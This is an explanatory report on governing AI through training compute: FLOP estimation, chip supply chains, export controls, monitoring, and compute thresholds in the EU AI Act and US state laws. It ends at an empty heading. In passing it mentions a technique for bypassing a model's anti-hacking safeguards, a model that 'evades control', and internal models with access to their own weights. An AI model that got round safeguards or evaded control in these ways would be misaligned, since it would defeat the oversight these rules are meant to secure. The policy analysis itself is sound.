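# Compute Thresholds and Controls as Means of Enforcing AI Safeguards

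## Training compute, chips and the ways a rule can attach to them

Compute governance is the use of computing power to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Developers train the most capable AI models by running very large numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and they need more chips to serve the finished models to customers. Governments can count, license or restrict the export of chips much more easily than datasets or training methods. The European Union already attaches legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Researchers have proposed going further by inspecting chip use and setting hard limits on the largest training runs.

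Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can use compute to see who is building what, to direct resources towards some uses and away from others, and to help enforce prohibitions. They also caution that compute alone does not determine what a model can do, and that some dangerous uses need little of it. Rules on compute are meant to secure safeguards, which are measures that make a model less likely to cause serious harm, such as testing, filters against misuse, security against theft, or the ability to shut the model down.

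### What compute measures

"Compute" means both the hardware and the amount of work the hardware does. The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in a format that allows fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these steps a chip performs each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, which runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

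A model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages. In pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines it for particular purposes. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, for instance by checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Inference, which comes after training, means running the finished model each time someone asks it a question or gives it a task.

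Training compute is the total FLOP used to create a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used to run it. Sources disagree about what training compute should include. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements now come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and that models which reason step by step need more training to learn to do so. This weakens the argument for leaving out post-training because it is small. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues, counts by default all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, rather than pre-training alone.

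### Estimating a training run

Outsiders can estimate the compute of a language model from two numbers: its parameters (N) and the tokens it trains on (D), a token being a word or a fragment of one. The rule of thumb goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, the model first makes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about 2N FLOP. The training algorithm then works back through the network to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass costs about twice as much, or 4N. The sum is 6N for every token, and over the whole run:

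training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient published example because Meta disclosed the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure for its training budget. The formula leaves out some computation, mainly that needed to relate each token to the others, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues included it for Llama and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

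A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N must count only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The correct estimate is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times too much, wrongly placing the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

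Running a model, known as inference, needs only the forward pass, so a model of Llama's size uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. A thousand-token answer takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, which one modern chip can do in seconds. About 47 billion such answers would use as much compute as the training run. That is 47 answers for each of a billion users, roughly the number OpenAI serves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and R&D.

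### From FLOP to chips and days

A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run, and the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because it works with any training technique and does not require a developer to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset. The two methods give similar answers when the information is good. When some inputs had to be guessed, the two estimates have usually been within a factor of two of each other.

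Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 has a peak of nearly 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, but chips are idle much of the time until data arrives, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10^14 to 4.3 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, 16,000 chips provide 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 69 days, and 10^26 takes about 181. The table repeats this calculation for other clusters.

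| H100s in use | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 181 days | 1.9 years | 5 years |
| 16,000 | 18 days | 69 days | 181 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 11 days | 29 days |
| 1,500,000 | 5 hours | 18 hours | 2 days |

The last row corresponds to the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, in November 2026. Its capacity is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips as a number of H100s. The row is idealised, because efficiency tends to fall as a cluster grows. Meta's fell from 43% to 41% of peak when it went from 8,192 chips to 16,384. But the table shows why rules about total FLOP and rules about access to chips are connected. A developer with few chips can in principle reach any total by waiting, but a five-year run is no use when, by Epoch AI's figures, the compute behind leading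 language models grows fivefold each year. Erben and colleagues say leading runs usually last two to four months, and think runs longer than a year are unlikely.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark estimates that training at 2024 prices would cost about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26. These estimates assume a price of $2 per chip-hour and add 50% for bugs and failures. They also assume an 8-bit number format, in which an H100 works twice as fast as in Meta's format. Using the 8-bit format would halve every time in the table without changing the FLOP count.

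Most developers do not publish how much compute they use for training, so figures for the leading models are partly guesswork. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If the trend up to then continued, there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. However, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. Evidently, a model can be close to the most advanced without using much more than 10^26 FLOP.

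### How compute reaches a developer

An AI chip passes through several companies before it is used to train a model. A designer such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a specialised factory, usually owned by a different company, manufactures it with machines that very few firms can build. The finished chips are installed in servers, which go into a data centre. In Meta's Llama cluster, each server held eight chips, each rack held two servers, and 192 racks made up a pod of 3,072 chips. Eight pods in one building formed a single network of 24,000 chips. Some developers, such as Meta and Google, own their data centres, but the owner is often a cloud provider. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Five large companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's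 count. The last step is for a developer to reserve thousands of chips for several weeks and start a training run.

### Four kinds of instrument

A rule can take hold at any of these points, and the main proposals differ in what they act on.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. It does not forbid the training. Heim and Koessler describe it as a first filter that should trigger notification and closer examination. They argue that the results of that examination, not the FLOP count, should decide which safeguards the model needs. Lawmakers can also set a threshold on computing capacity, measured in FLOP/s. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, on any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The cluster threshold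 equals the combined peak performance of about 100,000 H100s, and the duty to report would have applied however the owner used them.

An export control limits who can get chips by requiring suppliers to have a licence or by banning the export. It can also cover the machines that make chips and remote access to chips in another country. States use export controls against rivals who would never accept their laws, because the exporting government doesn't need the buyer's cooperation.

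Monitoring shows what chips are being used for, either by observing the chips directly or by examining records of their use. Sastry and colleagues discuss reports from cloud providers on large training runs, an international registry of AI chips, and technical methods that would reveal the type of work a chip is doing without exposing the customer's data. Monitoring does not prohibit anything itself, but it makes it possible to check compliance with other rules. Without it, the only evidence that a training run stayed below a compute threshold is the developer's own declaration.

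A compute cap forbids computation beyond a set limit, which may apply to one training run or to a whole class of work. A cap could use the same number as a threshold, but a developer who reaches 10^26 FLOP under a threshold files a notification and carries on, while one under a cap has to stop. Sastry and colleagues consider ways to enforce a cap, including physical limits on how fast chips can communicate, which would make it hard to join many of them into one large cluster, and requiring several parties to consent before a risky run could start.

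All four instruments assume that a developer who needs compute will accept safeguards as a condition of having it. Licensing applies this idea most directly. A government would require a licence to use compute above some quantity, grant it to developers who show adequate testing and security, and oblige cloud providers to refuse developers without one. Sastry and colleagues record critics' fears that licensing would shut out competitors and let the largest companies shape the rules in their own favour. Among the other instruments, a threshold on its own identifies the developer and leaves the penalty to ordinary law, and an export control carries a condition only if the exporting government is willing to allow sales to buyers who meet it. None of these instruments gives much leverage over a developer who has another source of chips, or over anyone who needs only a few.

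### Who the rules have to reach

The leading laboratories are the easiest to find because they cannot hide their scale, and they have the staff to comply with detailed rules. Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute available to each in December 2025 are about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, with wide margins of error for Google DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users, so a regulator that watched only these five would miss most of the chips.

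Smaller developers mostly rent their chips and train far below any current threshold. *UberWeb* puts the training compute of an 8-billion-parameter model from the company DatologyAI at 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/200 of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Many others skip pre-training and adapt an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

States write the rules and are also subject to those of other states. They compete for chips, which they buy for their own research and armed forces. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A government can fine a company within its jurisdiction, but to constrain another state it has to deny it chips or reach an agreement with it.

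Individuals who misuse models, for example to break into computer systems, do not need to train one. They can send requests to a company's model or download an open-weight one. Either way, they use compute for inference, and too little of it to trigger a rule with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Compute rules can affect them only through the safeguards that developers adopt before releasing a model.

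## Why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or people

Developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to build an AI model. A government could regulate any of these inputs, or regulate only the finished model. The best-known argument for choosing compute comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, non-profit institutes and OpenAI. They argue that large amounts of compute are easy to detect, that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, that officials can quantify compute, and that very few companies make the hardware.

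### Importance and ease of control

People often conflate two claims in the argument for governing compute. The first is that compute contributes more to AI progress than any other input, and the second is that it is the easiest input to control. These claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

Sastry and colleagues cite developers' spending on compute as evidence of its importance. Over thirteen years, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million. The computing performance a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from spending more on chips. Developers kept spending because larger training runs reliably produced better models. But the inputs are hard to rank by importance, because each depends on the others. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design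 behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as their predecessors. Researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, so some progress in algorithms depends on compute.

Compute governance does not depend on this ranking. It requires only that nobody can train a leading model without a great deal of compute, because whoever controls the chips can then set conditions. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) bases its case on the second claim and calls the approach particularly important "because it is feasible". If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, compute will matter less, though chips will still be as easy to control. If China builds its own complete chip industry, compute will matter just as much, but the United States will no longer control China's supply.

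### Detecting, withholding and counting chips

Large clusters are easy to detect because they use a lot of electricity. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 20,000 of these chips need more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The owner has to find a site, get permits and arrange a grid connection. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports an estimate from January 2026 that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. At the same ratio, a data centre with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need about one gigawatt.

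Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could build a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that a satellite image of it does not show what its computers are doing. Small training runs are also much harder to spot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

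Chips are physical objects, so their owner can exclude people from using them, for example by disconnecting a user. A chip that is busy with one customer's work also cannot do another's. A dataset or research paper, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy, and its author cannot recall the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

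Chips can still be smuggled. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite export controls. That is a large number, but small compared with the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A company that cannot buy chips may also be able to rent them in a data centre abroad, so a rule about ownership excludes a developer only if cloud providers have to follow it too.

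Compute is quantifiable in that anyone with access to the chips can count them and look up their speed, but outsiders usually lack that access. Most chip companies do not disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI infers the totals from revenue and other evidence. Its estimate for the chips Google designs for itself ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap larger than the 1.2 million it attributes to Anthropic in total. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them. A law would have to give officials access to sales records or to the machines before they could measure compute themselves.

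### The companies that supply compute

Concentrated supply makes compute easier to control because a government can reach thousands of chip users through a handful of suppliers. The supply chain starts with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips depend on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and in 2024 Sastry and colleagues reported that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, made these machines. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think manufacturers could make high-end chips without them, though much less efficiently.

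TSMC of Taiwan dominates chip manufacturing. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that it took 72.5% of the revenue of factories that make chips to other companies' designs. This figure covers every generation of chip. For the more advanced generations alone, Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share at about 90% in 2020. In the 2026 figures, Samsung has 5.9% and SMIC, the largest Chinese manufacturer, has 5.4%, according to *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026), which also reports that AI chips are keeping TSMC's advanced production lines full. A buyer who loses access to TSMC would therefore struggle to find the same capacity elsewhere. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites industry sources who say the company is increasingly open about its bargaining power.

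AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. Three companies supply nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* gives their rounded shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. SK hynix had 58% one quarter earlier, so the leader can change even though there are few suppliers.

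Chip design has become less concentrated. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the usual type of AI chip, at over 90%. That figure excludes the chips Google designs for its own use. Epoch AI estimates that Google's chips account for almost 4 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, so Nvidia can have supplied at most about four-fifths of the total. A rule aimed at Nvidia alone would miss Google, the largest single owner of AI compute.

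Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of the $143 billion cloud computing market in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). That market includes ordinary business computing as well as AI, so ownership of AI chips is a better measure. It has become more concentrated, with the five largest owners holding 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

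The facts of 2026 mostly support the claim that the supply chain is concentrated, with chip design the main exception. But these companies are in several countries. The United States can regulate Nvidia and the largest cloud providers alone, while rules for lithography, manufacturing or memory need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea.

### Seeing, steering and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues divide the uses of compute governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. For visibility, cloud providers could check the identity of large customers, as banks do, and report those customers' training runs. If a model caused harm, the regulator could ask the company hosting it to shut the model down and identify who was running it.

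Governments could allocate compute by reserving chips for defensive research, such as finding and repairing software flaws, or by subsidising access for universities and countries with few chips of their own. Several states could pool their compute in a joint laboratory. Governments could also slow or speed up AI development overall by making compute scarcer or more plentiful.

The mildest form of enforcement is licensing through cloud providers, who could also cut off a developer's access to chips if it later broke the rules. A more drastic proposal would build the licence into the chip, which would slow down or stop working unless the regulator renewed the licence. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers could use this mechanism to disable important computers, and they would consider it only where the expected harm from AI was extremely high.

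Some of these ideas are much closer to use than others. Cloud providers already record chip-hours and power use for billing, and Ansari rates monitoring based on such records as deployable now but controls inside the chip as among the least mature. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of the measures would be desirable.

### Other places to attach a rule

The table compares compute with the alternatives. The ratings in the first five rows come from Sastry and colleagues. They did not rate electricity or model release, so the ratings in the last two rows come from applying the same tests to the evidence discussed below.

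| Control point | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled staff | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Electricity | High for large sites | Medium | High | Low |
| Release of a model | High if public, low if internal | High if hosted, low for open weights | Medium | High |

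Data and algorithms are hard to govern because they are easy to copy. Companies can keep them secret, and the leading laboratories now publish less about their methods than they used to. But once data or an algorithm is public, a ban mostly restrains people who obey the law, while criminals and foreign developers keep using their copies.

Skilled people are scarce, and governments influence where they work through visas and research funding. Stronger controls would conflict with freedom of association and thought. Officials also have no good way to measure talent, since citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field. Staff, however, can exert control themselves by refusing to work on a project. Google gave up Project Maven, a US military contract, after its employees protested.

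Electricity is more useful for finding chips than for deciding who may use them. Large data centres need it and utilities already meter it, but meter readings don't show whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation or other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often a regulator relying on power data would be mistaken. Electricity also has many suppliers, and a data centre can generate its own.

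The trained model is valuable, and at first only its developer has it. But running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so a thief could use stolen weights (the trained parameters) almost anywhere. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that control is permanently lost if the developer publishes the weights. American law adds further obstacles. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

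Most industries are regulated at the point of sale, which for AI would mean the release of the finished model. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules but consider them insufficient for the most severe risks. Someone may steal a model before its release. A developer may also use a dangerous model internally, where release rules would not apply and the model could have access to private code and even its own weights.

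### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The United States has already shown how much it can do at the point of release. Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department under export control law at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026 (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order barred every foreign national from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Khawam explains that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide that night.

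Anthropic believed the government had imposed the export controls because of a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find, but it complied. The government lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026), although Mythos 5 returned at first only to American organisations.

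Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that licensing now exists in practice. But the president's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but kept it secret. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

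The episode is strong evidence that a government can control a few large firms directly. Officials knew which company to write to, so they did not need to count chips or estimate FLOP. This worked because both models ran on computers Anthropic controlled and Anthropic was subject to US law. A similar letter to the publisher of an open-weight model would not have recalled copies that had already been downloaded.

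The order is weaker evidence that governments can enforce safeguards this way. It came after Anthropic had trained and released the models, too late to prevent a theft or an accident inside the company. Anthropic also says the letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company had no stated standard to meet. Compute rules could give governments earlier warning about the largest American laboratories and some knowledge of what happens there before release. The rules matter more for developers that a government does not know about, or that are abroad and can ignore its letters.

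### Privacy, concentrated power and fading leverage

A government that can withhold compute could also misuse that power. Besides the risk that large companies shape the rules, Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over compute could help authoritarian governments suppress dissent. The events of June make such misuse easier to imagine. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that a president could secretly give one political party early access, or hold back a company's model to benefit a competitor. Heath (2026) objects in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order relies on broad discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal limits on what regulators may demand, public consultation, whistleblower protection and court review. In its statement, Anthropic also supports giving the government power to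 block unsafe releases, provided that this power rests on a transparent process set out in law.

Monitoring compute creates a privacy risk because usage records can reveal what people and companies are working on. Competitors could also learn from a leak how much they would have to spend to match a model. As their main remedy, Sastry and colleagues propose exempting small-scale computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules that applied only to large numbers of data-centre AI chips would not affect ordinary computer users.

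Sastry and colleagues also expect compute controls to become less effective. Chips get cheaper, better algorithms need less compute for the same result, and new methods may let developers split a training run between several smaller data centres. More developers will therefore be able to reach any fixed level of capability. The most advanced models at any given time may still need enormous clusters, so regulators could keep control of those models even as they lose control of capabilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier. This would be inadequate if those older capabilities are already dangerous.

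Restrictions encourage buyers to look for other suppliers. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, measured by the chips' rated speed, after official Nvidia sales there paused. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The concentrated supply chain still gives the United States and its partners an advantage, but they may not have long to build on it. Ansari cites estimates that controls inside chips would take between eighteen months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. In that assessment, the supply chain may not stay concentrated enough for such controls to be practical for much longer than this. Sastry and colleagues would use the time to prepare for the loss of control over compute, by using the large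 clusters that governments can still regulate to develop defences against AI that runs on chips they cannot regulate.

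## How compute thresholds work in law

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the company had no stated standard to meet. A compute threshold at least lets developers work out in advance whether a law applies to them. To write one, lawmakers have to decide which operations to include, who counts them, what duties follow and who may change the threshold. The European Union and the American states have made different choices, and politicians and companies in Washington are arguing about a national threshold.

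### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Providers must document these models and adopt a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

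Compute is only a stand-in for the actual legal test, which Heim and Koessler explain is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a model will cross it. The provider may then argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission agrees, the heavier duties no longer apply. Otherwise the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act describes these duties vaguely, and a code of practice fills in the detail. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

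The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It considers criteria such as the number of parameters, the quality of the training data, the number of users and the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses there use it. This power lets the Commission deal with a model that becomes dangerous with unusually little compute, although officials have to notice the model first.

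Providers calculate their own training compute. An explanatory passage in the Act says the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). Besides the small size of later training, Heim and Koessler gave two other reasons for counting only pre-training. The research linking compute to performance measured pre-training alone, and many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep measuring the compute. The Commission's guidelines nevertheless follow the Act's broader count. They let providers estimate compute from either the hardware or the model's design, and they accept an error of up to 30%. This margin is small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds, but it could determine whether a model close to a threshold is counted as exceeding it.

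The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modification would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning in 2024 usually used 1% of the original compute, far below that level. If a company doesn't know the original figure for a systemic-risk model, it can use a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

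The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without new legislation, though the European Parliament or the member states can block the change. The Act requires it to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware may reflect a misunderstanding. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable, while cheaper chips only let more companies afford to train one, which may leave the Commission with more developers to supervise.

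### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) describes it as the first state law to impose broad safety and transparency duties on developers of advanced models. The law's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so developers cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The EU's wording covers only floating-point operations.

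A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, but only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A startup that downloads an open-weight model above the threshold and fine-tunes it slightly does not qualify, because another company did most of the training.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious crimes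 or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

Frontier developers have heavier duties if they and their affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply as a result, how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage risks from using models internally. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from these large developers, but not from smaller frontier developers that ignore their own duties under the law.

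The law's required disclosures don't include a model's FLOP figure, so a company can decide privately that its model falls below the 10^26 threshold. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify them, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of how much the developer had spent on compute. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained on its outputs) at a cost above $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments agreed with her brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 figure and a $500 million revenue test in place of the spending test. The remaining differences are mostly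 in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois followed with SB 315. By August 2026, three states had laws requiring safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same general pattern in American bills. These bills often combine a high compute threshold with a test of revenue or compute spending, while the EU sets a lower threshold and can add smaller models one at a time.

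### Two federal rules that no longer apply

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Companies had to report planned and ongoing training, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not directly require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to lead companies to do it anyway, since none would want to look irresponsible. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23. The Secretary of Commerce could update all these numbers.

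President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, came out a month later. The main threshold may therefore never have applied to a released model, although companies may have had to report training runs in progress.

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in its last week, used the same figure for export controls. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of many closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework.

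### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds because a developer can estimate training compute at little cost before training starts. They accept that compute is a very crude measure of risk. More compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean more capability, and more capability usually means more risk, but each of these relationships has exceptions. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are a better guide to risk, but they are difficult and cannot begin until there is a model to test.

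This is why Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. They think cruder measures should trigger duties that are cheaper to meet and easier to reverse. Regulators in other fields already use thresholds as first filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before fully assessing the risk, and the EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there to assess their systemic risks.

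Heim and Koessler would let compute alone trigger some safeguards, such as protecting the weights against theft, as long as the company can drop them if its model turns out to be harmless. They also point out that most AI rules should ignore compute. A biased hiring system can harm applicants whatever its size, and a small model can infringe copyright.

The EU's procedure fits this argument well because providers can rebut the presumption. SB 53 doesn't allow rebuttal, so a developer above 10^26 operations has to comply even if its model is harmless. Its basic duties are mostly about disclosure, though, so covering a harmless model by mistake is less burdensome. For large developers, SB 53 adds a second stage, in which safeguards depend on tests for dangerous capabilities. But each company decides what counts as dangerous, and the state only requires it to publish its standard and follow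 it.

### Adding revenue, users or evaluations

A law can narrow its coverage by requiring a second test in addition to a compute threshold, or widen it by accepting either one. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million, which protects smaller companies from fixed compliance costs. The EU treats a model as risky if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP or if the Commission designates it on other grounds, so the rules can also cover models below the threshold.

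Heim and Koessler favour adding evaluations to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used. Neither can replace compute as the first filter, because nobody knows how many users a model will have before its release. Revenue is available earlier, but it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance better than it measures danger. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The law's revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's figures, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could train the world's largest model and still avoid the heavier duties.

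### How many models will cross the line

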